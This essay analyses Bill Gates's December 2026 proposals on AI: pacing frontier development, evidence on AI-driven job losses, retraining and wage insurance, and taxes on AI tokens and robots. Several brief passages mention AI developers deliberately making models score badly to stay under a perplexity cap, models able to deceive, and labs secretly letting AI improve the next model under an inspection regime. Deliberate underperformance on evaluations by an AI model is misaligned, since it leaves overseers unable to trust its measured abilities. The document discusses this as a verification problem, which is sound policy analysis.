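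Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. The six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, since rivals can use the time Anthropic loses. But Karpf's objection applies whatever Amodei's motives are, because even an honest company should not decide how much risk everyone else has to accept. Gates made much the same argument in August, writing that in a democracy it is "not their role to decide these things".

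#### Altman and Brockman's limits on ability

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits over time, but before each increase they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

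Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, dismissed this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes is right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody independent judges them, because a company could then fail and have to wait.

Limits on ability also need a unit, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how unsure it is. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that no company's model could go below until its safeguards had caught up. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

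Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as one good measure among several. He quoted an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power, because AI progress comes partly from using computing power more efficiently.

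Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could easily game it. A limit would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

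The second problem is serious because companies under a limit would want their models to look weak, and it is much easier to do badly on a test on purpose than to do well. Normally they want good scores, which they have to earn.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less than that, because companies would move money and staff into the parts of training that the cap did not cover. Ivanov cautions that closed models may behave differently.

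Half speed would still be a large change. But a model could become dangerous at hacking or biology without reaching a limit based on perplexity alone, so a workable agreement would also have to test those abilities directly.

#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders called AI a national emergency in early December, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.

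The bill fixes one weakness in the companies' plans, because American developers could not withdraw from it when it became inconvenient. Its definitions are harder to defend, because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that this would include models already in use. An American ban would also not bind China.

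In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is much closer to Amodei's speed limits than to the original bill. Amodei would allow self-improvement under supervision and Casar would forbid it, but both proposals would need a legal definition of AI that builds better AI and inspectors who could recognize it inside a company.

### What Gates endorsed in December

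According to Fried, Gates said in his letter to Congress that he agreed with both Amodei's essay and Altman and Brockman's. He also asked in the letter for a regulator with legal powers, so his agreement need not mean that he trusts companies to enforce their own limits. He did not say in August that he expected companies to lead.

But agreeing with both essays leaves Congress with a choice, because Amodei wants legislation that limits speed, while Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to ability. Stan's seven steps leave that choice open. They include safety evaluations and enforcement powers but no waiting period, limit on self-improvement or cap on ability, so lawmakers could follow them exactly without slowing development.

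Gates wrote that new models are getting better at checking their work and improving themselves, and that there is "no limit to how much better" AI can become. He offered this as a reason to act quickly. It also strengthens the case for deliberate limits because, if he is right, AI will not stop improving at a safe level by itself.

### The case against slowing

If AI is as useful as its developers hope, slowing its development would delay cures, and some people would die who could have been saved. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

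Slowing AI development would mainly delay discoveries that need better models than today's. Many of the benefits Gates describes are possible with existing models. Hospitals already use AI to analyse scans, and farmers in poor countries could get much better advice if somebody adapted existing models to local languages and crops. Gates told Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" while most of the bad is imminent. Governments could slow the development of more advanced models while speeding up these uses of existing ones.

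Amodei also thinks researchers could use the extra time to examine how current models misbehave and try to fix it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

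Competition with China is the harder objection, and a year or two is much longer than the American lead. In the spring, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If American companies went at half speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, that lead would disappear in about eight months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. But Amodei's claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead depends on also slowing China, through an agreement or export controls on advanced chips.

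Gates's support for export controls conflicts with his support for an agreement with China to slow AI development. The controls may preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the United States wants an agreement in order to stay ahead. American negotiators could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, although that would give up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China was complying.

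Any such agreement would be hard to verify. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who opposed a moratorium in 2023, pointed out that rivals can develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. The largest training runs need huge data centers, which are difficult to hide, but improvements in software and reinforcement learning leave few outward signs. Inspectors could probably detect a secret project that used vastly more computing power to get far ahead, but they would have much more trouble detecting a laboratory that stayed within the agreed computing limit and secretly let its AI improve the next model.

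## Preparing for permanent job losses

Gates does not expect governments to slow AI down much, so he wants them to prepare for its effects on work. In the fourth step of his December letter, he asks Congress to track job losses caused by AI, pay for retraining now and set up large support programs. He admits the effect is still fairly small, but warns that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late", as Marsano reported.

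Congress would be spending money based on a forecast of permanent job losses. The case for the spending depends on Gates's claim that AI differs from earlier labor-saving technologies, which put many people out of work but also led to new jobs.

### Why Gates expects fewer jobs

His argument has five steps, most of which appear in Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026):

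1. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of labor, and the new jobs that followed still needed human thought. A farmhand's grandchildren could work in an office.
2. AI substitutes for thought itself, so it can do many of the new jobs as well as the old ones.
3. AI reaches every sector at about the same time, because it runs on devices people already own and understands ordinary language. Workers can't escape it by changing industry.
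4. A firm that automates can cut its prices, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers.
5. Once AI makes almost no mistakes, firms no longer need a person to check its work.

Gates expects this to happen within a decade and to leave "far fewer" jobs than exist today unless governments adopt the right policies, according to CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs*.

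The second step matters most. Without it, the losses might be sudden and painful but not permanent, because displaced workers would eventually move into new work that still needed a human mind.

The third step is the weakest. An employee can open a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital or insurer needs much longer to change its software, contracts and procedures to manage with fewer staff. Surveys cited by the Stanford economists discussed below found that nearly half of American workers were using AI by 2025, yet no general fall in employment had followed. If AI spreads unevenly, industries that adopt it late can hire workers from early adopters, at least for a while.

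How soon the fifth step happens depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A shop might accept one wrong answer in a thousand from its customer support, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first probably could not. Employers also keep people on so that somebody is responsible when things go wrong, and they would still have that reason if the software improved.

### The Stanford payroll study

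The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), three economists at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They analyzed records from the payroll company ADP, following the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI with existing ratings of how easily a language model could automate its tasks. They then ranked the occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. As a check, they used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish between handing a task over to the AI and getting help with it.

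The main comparison covers workers aged 22 to 25. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is 19 percent. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 percent. (The first version of the study headlined 13 percent, but the economists had used a different method, so comparing that figure with the new one exaggerates the change.)

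Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Firms mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people and did not dismiss more of those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment held steady or grew in those where people mostly use it as an assistant.

The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice. New graduates mostly have the first kind to offer. If the economists are right, Gates's second step has begun for beginners. But that step also requires AI to replace experienced people, and the payroll records do not show that yet.

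The 19 percent figure is also easy to misread as a share of jobs lost. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes an electrician, exposed employment falls and unexposed employment rises, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2 percent. Among workers of all ages, it grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors say they see no economy-wide displacement.

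### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Critics have offered other explanations for the trouble young workers are having. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring at technology companies or distortions from remote work. Brynjolfsson told the magazine, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

The Stanford economists tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other differences between them:

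| Adjustment | How far young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates therefore explain very little of the gap. Over-hiring by technology companies cannot explain most of it either, because the gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

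Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, so something other than AI may have hurt graduates in general. However, AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education might remove part of AI's effect. The economists acknowledge both possibilities. They also found that some of the differences between exposed and unexposed occupations predate ChatGPT, and that the gap is wider in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

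Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that employers are hiring and firing less than usual, which hurts people looking for a first job. Hiring has slowed for workers of every age. But a general slowdown alone should have hurt young people about equally in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs, unless graduates depend more on new hiring because they start work later. The economists tested that possibility and found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

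Broader studies have found little disruption. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT than it did when computers and the internet arrived. That finding is awkward for Gates, who rejects comparisons between AI and those technologies. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies came before the AI agents of 2026, which can complete long tasks alone, so they are better evidence of how slowly firms adopted the early tools than of what current ones will do.

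### What the latest figures show

Gates published his letter on the day the government released its jobs report for November. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force, and people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed.

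Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers would probably be offering more money if workers were that scarce.

None of this shows that AI was responsible. The labor force has shrunk by a million people in a year, but retirement and lower immigration can also shrink it. AI also creates some jobs, and Rainey credits heavy investment in it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. A 4 percent unemployment rate is good evidence that mass displacement hasn't begun, but the rate would barely rise if job losses mainly affected people in their early twenties.

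### Will new jobs appear?

Many economists reply to Gates that people have predicted permanent job losses before and been wrong. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. Suppose AI lets one lawyer do the work of two. If lower fees lead clients to buy three times as much legal work, law firms will need 50 percent more lawyers. If clients buy only 20 percent more, firms will need 40 percent fewer. Customers also spend their savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.

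New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. When Gates first proposed taxing robots, Fortune (2017) published a reply arguing that computer automation was increasing employment in most industries. The article conceded that some industries had shrunk enormously. American steelmakers employed about 500,000 people in the 1950s but only about 100,000 by 2017.

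Gates told The New York Times that earlier breakthroughs had created more jobs than they eliminated, but that AI is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He called this "a hell of a claim". He argues that AI is different because it will spread across the economy, and no industry will have enough room for workers who lose their jobs in another. In his essay, he adds that most of the new jobs will require skills that take many years to learn.

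Gates expects software engineering to lose fewer jobs than other fields, because cheaper software will create more demand, "as long as some tasks, such as design, are better done by humans". The same condition could apply to almost any job. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and a person has to do the rest, that person can produce ten times as much and may be more valuable than before, but the employer needs nobody if AI can do the last tenth too.

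Employment in an occupation could therefore hold up until shortly before it collapses, so today's healthy employment figures are weaker evidence against Gates than they seem. But they are not evidence for him either, and economists can reasonably ask him to show that AI is close to doing the last tenth of many jobs. His experience with Claude Code is in programming, where that is easiest to believe.

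Even if AI could do everything better than people, some paid work would probably remain, because computing capacity is limited and its owners would use it where it earns the most. But the wages could be terrible. Gates mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. The worker could compete by accepting $10, and would then count as employed in official figures. So far the Stanford economists have found changes in hiring but not in base pay. If Gates is right, wages may eventually be a better measure of AI's effect on workers than the unemployment rate.

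### The Great Depression comparison

Gates brings up the 1930s in both the essay and the letter, and these references are easy to misread as predicting another Depression. In the Axios story on the letter, Fried reports that he pointed to the scale of the government's response during the Depression and the Covid pandemic. Axios's one-line summary of the story goes further, describing him as warning of "Depression-scale job losses".

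In his essay, Gates says he expects AI's effect on jobs to last longer than the Great Depression's, even if it is smaller, because it "will not go away with an economic cycle". Unemployment stayed above 10 percent for much of the 1930s but eventually fell.

In the 1930s, factories stood idle because people could not afford their products, and government spending could help restart production. If AI takes over the work, the economy may already be producing plenty, and more government spending could pay for more AI instead of restoring jobs.

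This also makes his historical examples less reassuring than he suggests. He argues that only the federal government can act on the necessary scale, and cites the public jobs programs of the Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars spent during Covid. These show that the government can help millions of people quickly, but in each case private employers eventually wanted the workers back. If Gates is right that many jobs will never return, the programs he wants would have no obvious end date and would cost far more than a temporary rescue.

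### Robots by 2030

Gates expects competition beyond desk work too. He predicts that by the end of the decade, "smart" robots will begin to compete with people on some physical tasks, for example in construction and hospitality. He thinks Americans underestimate robots because much of the advanced work is happening in China. He is right about China's importance, since its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

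Taken literally, the forecast is modest. Specialized machines already print floor plans on building sites and finish drywall, and wheeled robots carry food in some restaurants. The forecast will come true if smarter versions of these machines take over just a few more tasks by 2030, which seems likely.

It is much less certain that a general-purpose robot could replace a construction worker or hotel cleaner by then. Such a robot would need to handle unfamiliar objects safely in cluttered places. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn this from videos of people, because videos do not record touch. Developers might solve the problem in another way, but they also have to make the robots cheap. A $60,000 robot that lasts three years and works 2,000 hours a year costs $10 an hour before repairs and electricity, and the same work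 costs more if the robot is slower than a person.

In his essay, Gates concedes that robots "are not as far along as AI", although he expects them to become much cheaper eventually. Physical jobs may therefore absorb some displaced office workers for several years, which weakens his claim that AI will reach every sector at once. However, a 50-year-old paralegal may not be able or willing to become a roofer.

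### Counting jobs that firms never fill

Better job tracking is the easiest of Gates's requests to defend, because it would cost little and be useful even if he were wrong. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) already introduced a regularly updated Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. But its data come from one private company's customers, which are larger than the average firm. The government's monthly household survey represents the whole country, but is too small to give reliable figures for groups such as 23-year-old paralegals.

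One way to track job losses from AI is to ask companies. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months no company said yes. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large employers report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department. But a company may not know how much AI contributed to a decision. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway because it sounds modern, or avoid mentioning it because it angers the public.

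Counting layoffs would also miss most of what the Stanford economists found, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates dismisses nobody, and the people it would have hired don't know they would have been. Congress would learn more by improving the earnings records that employers already send to state unemployment offices. These records cover nearly every worker, but most states don't record occupations. If they did, officials could see which occupations and age groups hiring was falling in, without asking companies to explain why.

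### How well retraining works

Retraining has a mixed record. The US Labor Department tested its main programs for adults and displaced workers in a large randomized trial, with final results released in 2017. One-to-one help from an employment counselor raised people's earnings, but adding access to training money did not raise them further, at least within two and a half years.

Researchers reached conflicting conclusions about Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were still earning less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent time in class. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications were assigned, almost at random, to stricter or more lenient government investigators. Those who got the help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten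 years, but by the end of the decade they were no longer earning more per year.

Programs that train people for specific jobs in one industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four such programs and found that participants earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after training. These programs work closely with employers and select applicants carefully, so the government could not easily run them for millions of people. Some also trained people for computer support and office jobs, which are now among the more exposed to AI.

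Retraining can therefore help when employers want a particular skill and the people running the program know which one. If AI keeps improving as quickly as Gates expects, both conditions become harder to meet, and a two-year course might prepare someone for a job that no longer exists by graduation. Gates expects AI to outperform people at so many kinds of work that retraining alone won't be enough, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He also thinks it unreasonable to tell a 55-year-old construction worker to find fulfilment in an elder care facility.

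### Support for people who earn less

Gates wants assistance to reach workers who lose their jobs, people whose hours or wages fall, and communities where the losses are concentrated (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He is right to include people who still have jobs, because unemployment insurance may not help a worker who takes a much worse job.

However, the list leaves out the group with the strongest evidence of harm. A graduate who never gets a first job has lost neither a job nor wages, and usually can't claim unemployment benefits without a recent work record. Subsidized apprenticeships, or temporary payments to firms that hire beginners, would help these people more directly. These measures might also benefit employers later, since a firm that hires no juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff unless AI can replace them too.

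The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, writing in GeekWire, proposes combining retraining for older workers with extra pay for those who end up in lower-paid jobs. He would fund this by taxing labor and capital equally. Trade Adjustment Assistance used to offer workers over 50 a similar benefit, called wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman and two coauthors found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the program probably paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Wage insurance can supplement pay in any lower-paid job, so officials don't have to predict which skills AI will replace, but it doesn't help people who can't find work.

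Congress could act before the argument about permanent losses is settled. It could improve job tracking and test wage insurance and assistance for first-time workers now, then pass larger programs that would start automatically if, say, employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations fell for several quarters. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough. This approach would address Gates's warning about waiting too long without committing trillions of dollars to losses that may never come. Choosing the trigger would be difficult, because a recession could also set it off and the national unemployment rate might miss people who have stopped looking for work or accepted much lower pay.

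## Taxing AI tokens and robots

Gates would pay for part of this support by taxing AI tokens and robots. If fewer people work, the government collects less income tax just when more people need its help. He also hopes the tax would make employers slower to replace people.

### From the 2017 robot tax to the December letter

Gates first argued for a robot tax in 2017, in an interview with the news site Quartz. Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*, quotes Gates's example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work. The government taxes those earnings, so if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Gates wanted to spend the money on care for the elderly and smaller school classes. He was willing to slow automation somewhat, and thought a tax was better than a ban.

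The idea won little support. EU lawmakers rejected a plan to tax robot owners the same month. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, Pringle (2026) recalls that former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called Gates's version "protectionism against progress".

In the August essay, Gates extended the proposed tax to AI tokens because software can now replace office workers too. He argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot at once. He did not specify a rate, but wanted to target the tax so that it would not slow uses such as making medicine and education cheaper.

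Gates is more cautious in his December letter. Marsano reported that he urges lawmakers to consider changing tax laws to encourage employment over automation. Congress could do that without taxing tokens, for example by cutting payroll taxes. The softer wording may attract lawmakers who would not vote for a robot tax, but it leaves them to decide what to tax and how much.

### Slowing automation or raising money

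A robot tax has trouble achieving both of Gates's aims at once. Suppose companies plan to buy 1,000 robots, each of which would replace one worker, and the government charges $15,000 per robot. If the companies still buy them all, the government collects $15 million and saves no jobs. If the tax stops them from buying any, all 1,000 workers keep their jobs and the government collects nothing.

This conflict is milder than it looks, because people who keep their jobs go on paying tax and don't need retraining. The worst outcome is a tax that neither protects jobs nor raises revenue, which could happen, for example, if a company moved its factory abroad.

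Gates wants to slow the replacement of workers only "a little", which suggests a low tax rate. A low rate would mainly raise money, so the case for it depends on how much the government will need new revenue. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. The gain could be smaller if more of the new income goes to owners of capital than to workers. AI could therefore put millions of people out of work while total tax revenue rises, and the government would have some money to help those people even without a token tax.

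### Does the tax code favor machines?

Gates describes the rules correctly but leaves out that employers can deduct wages as well as the cost of robots. Suppose a company can either employ someone for $50,000 a year or buy a $150,000 robot that does the same work for three years. Employer payroll tax is 7.65 percent at this wage, and the federal tax on company profits is 21 percent. The comparison ignores interest, repairs and electricity.

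| | Worker, three years | Robot, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or purchase price | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Employer payroll tax | $11,475 | $0 |
| Cost before deductions | $161,475 | $150,000 |
| Saving on profit tax | $33,910 | $31,500 |
| Final cost | $127,565 | $118,500 |

The robot is $9,065 cheaper, and the whole difference comes from payroll tax. The company deducts its full costs in both cases.

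The immediate write-off affects only the timing of the deduction. A company deducts the price of a robot when it buys it, just as it deducts wages when it pays them. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over three years, the delay would cost it about $2,300 at an interest rate of 8 percent. Ending the write-off would therefore make the robot more expensive, but by much less than payroll tax adds to the cost of a worker. If the company borrows to buy the robot, however, it can often deduct the interest as well, and the two deductions together can amount to a subsidy.

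The gap is wider when the worker's own taxes are included. A single person earning $50,000 pays another $3,825 in payroll tax and about $3,800 in federal income tax. The employer spends $53,825 a year, while the worker takes home about $42,400 a year, or roughly $127,000 over three years. Without taxes on labor, the employer and worker could agree on a wage that made the worker cheaper than the robot. But this comparison overstates the distortion somewhat, since the worker also earns a pension by paying payroll tax, and the robot's price includes taxes on the people who built it.

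A company that buys tokens deducts them as a running cost, just as it deducts wages. Gates's complaint about write-offs therefore doesn't apply to tokens, although his complaint about payroll tax does.

Broader estimates also support him. In the 2020 paper *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated effective tax rates, which measure how much taxes reduce the return on labor and on capital. The rate on labor was 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts, which introduced a temporary full write-off. Congress made the write-off permanent in 2025, so today's rate is probably closer to 5 percent. In the economists' model, taxing labor at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent would raise employment by 4 percent.

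### What falling prices do to a token tax

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen extremely fast. Oren Etzioni's GeekWire article cites figures from Stanford's AI Index for models about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. A million tokens from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

Suppose an AI system needs 500 million tokens a year to do one office worker's job. The government could charge a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per token. The two taxes below start out equal:

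| | At $20 per million tokens | At $0.07 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the tokens | $10,000 | $35 |
| Tax of 2 percent | $200 | $0.70 |
| Tax of $0.40 per million tokens | $200 | $200 |

The percentage tax collects almost nothing. The fixed charge still collects $200, but that is nearly six times the price of the tokens. It could end cheap uses, such as a free tutor for schoolchildren, without saving the job of the office worker, who costs the employer $53,825 a year. To match the employer's payroll tax on that worker, the charge would have to be $7.65 per million tokens, or about 109 times their price.

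Etzioni concludes that a token tax would tie the safety net "to a number that falls every year". He is right about the price, but revenue from a percentage tax depends on total spending. Companies now use far more tokens than in 2022, partly because AI agents work on one task for hours, and many pay for newer models that cost much more than $0.07. Revenue could easily grow while the price of a token falls. If people kept using the same kind of model, they would need about 286 times as many tokens to keep revenue steady.

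A fixed charge per token also gives developers a reason to make each token cover more text. They choose how their models divide text into tokens, so a company could halve its tax by doubling the amount of text in each one. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin similarly asks how anyone would identify a single token in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A percentage tax largely avoids this problem, because changing the size of a token doesn't change what the customer pays for the work.

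### Taxing use instead of lost jobs

Etzioni would accept the robot tax "tomorrow" but drop the token tax, which he compares to taxing keystrokes. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a system that replaces a 40-person customer center might use relatively few. The school could therefore pay more tax than the company.

The tax could exempt education and medicine, which Gates already wants to spare. But a hospital may use the same model to look for tumors and to replace its billing staff, and the tax office would have to separate the two uses. Companies would also have good reason to classify as much of their AI use as possible under training or research.

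Much of this objection also applies to robots, though Etzioni doesn't say so. A robot may replace a welder, handle radioactive waste that is too dangerous for people, or let a factory expand and hire more workers. Robert Seamans of New York University warned in 2017 that a robot tax could reduce hiring and wage growth where robots and workers complement each other.

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that added jobs. Fortune reported in 2017 that they cut the number of employees in an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13, but made branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them and the number of tellers grew. A tax on cash machines could have prevented some of that hiring. Teller employment has since fallen sharply as customers moved to online banking, so the jobs a machine creates at first may not last. Governments would need to adjust a robot tax as such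 effects change.

Collecting a token tax is also hard, because people can run AI on their own laptops and phones, or on servers in countries that don't tax it. Etzioni says every dollar of tax on American AI services would make Chinese models look cheaper. Robots are easier to tax because they have to be where the work is, and inspectors can count them. However, Holtz-Eakin asks, "What counts as one robot?" Self-checkout machines and dishwashers also do human work. Manufacturers can also move production abroad.

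Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied to the practical objection in The American Prospect by pointing out that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. This makes a tax on hosted models workable, and it could reach foreign ones, since many countries already require foreign companies to collect sales taxes on digital services. A model on someone's own computer is much harder to tax. The rate also matters, because few businesses would change suppliers to avoid a 2 percent tax, but many would if the tax multiplied the price several times.

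### The bills of 2026

Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August, almost three weeks before Gates's essay. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or lower, and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

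According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the bill values tokens at their market price, which avoids the problems of a fixed charge. The bill also uses a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none.

If a company sells its tokens at market prices, 3 percent of its revenue will be more than 2 percent of the tokens' value. The bill would therefore mostly work as a tax on AI revenue, and the token calculation would probably matter only for companies that give AI away or use it themselves. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company that runs an open-weight model would also pay the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. This would close part of the gap Etzioni identified, but someone would have to prove why the company was using the model.

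The starting rates would hardly slow automation. If AI does an employee's work for $10,000, a 3 percent tax adds $300. The tax would collect $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to retrain 300,000 people at $10,000 each. Linking the rate to unemployment helps the fund grow when more people need it, but in an ordinary recession AI companies would pay more because of job losses they hadn't caused.

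Some people in the industry would accept such a tax. Amodei has suggested a tax of 3 percent of the revenue from using models, which he called a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it would cost his company money. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10 percent on its token use.

Other Democrats, and the independent Bernie Sanders, would tax different parts of the industry, according to Osmonbekov and to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*:

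| Proposal | What it would tax | Planned use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden's draft | The receipts of US data center operators, who would also lose the immediate write-off and other tax breaks | Help for workers and others whom AI harms |
| Representative Andrea Salinas's bill | Electricity in data centers with over 1 megawatt of capacity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, affordable housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
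| Sanders's bill | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time tax of half their shares | A public fund that gives Americans a stake in the companies |

Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. An electricity tax is simple to collect because data centers already have meters, but it would also fall on email and video streaming. Sanders's tax is a poor fit for Gates's aim of slowing automation because it would transfer wealth from the companies' owners to the public without making AI more expensive for employers to use.

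All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, the one Gates addressed in his letter.

### How high a robot tax should be

Economists have a general reason to dislike taxes on machines. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things businesses use for production, even if it cares a great deal about inequality. It should let businesses produce as much as they can and then tax what people earn or consume. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares a tax on AI computing to a tax on ladders meant to protect people who climb trees for coconuts with their bare hands. He would make ladders cheap and "tax the coconuts" instead.

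The result assumes that the government has very flexible taxes on everything else. In practice, a tax office can see that someone earns little but not whether a robot caused it. A small robot tax can then help, because it raises the wages of people who compete with robots.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles calculated how long such a tax should last. In their model, older workers do routine jobs and cannot switch, while young people choose an occupation knowing that robots are coming. The best tax starts at roughly 5 percent and falls to zero over about three decades, as the older workers retire. After that, nobody is stuck in a routine job, and a robot tax would only reduce output.

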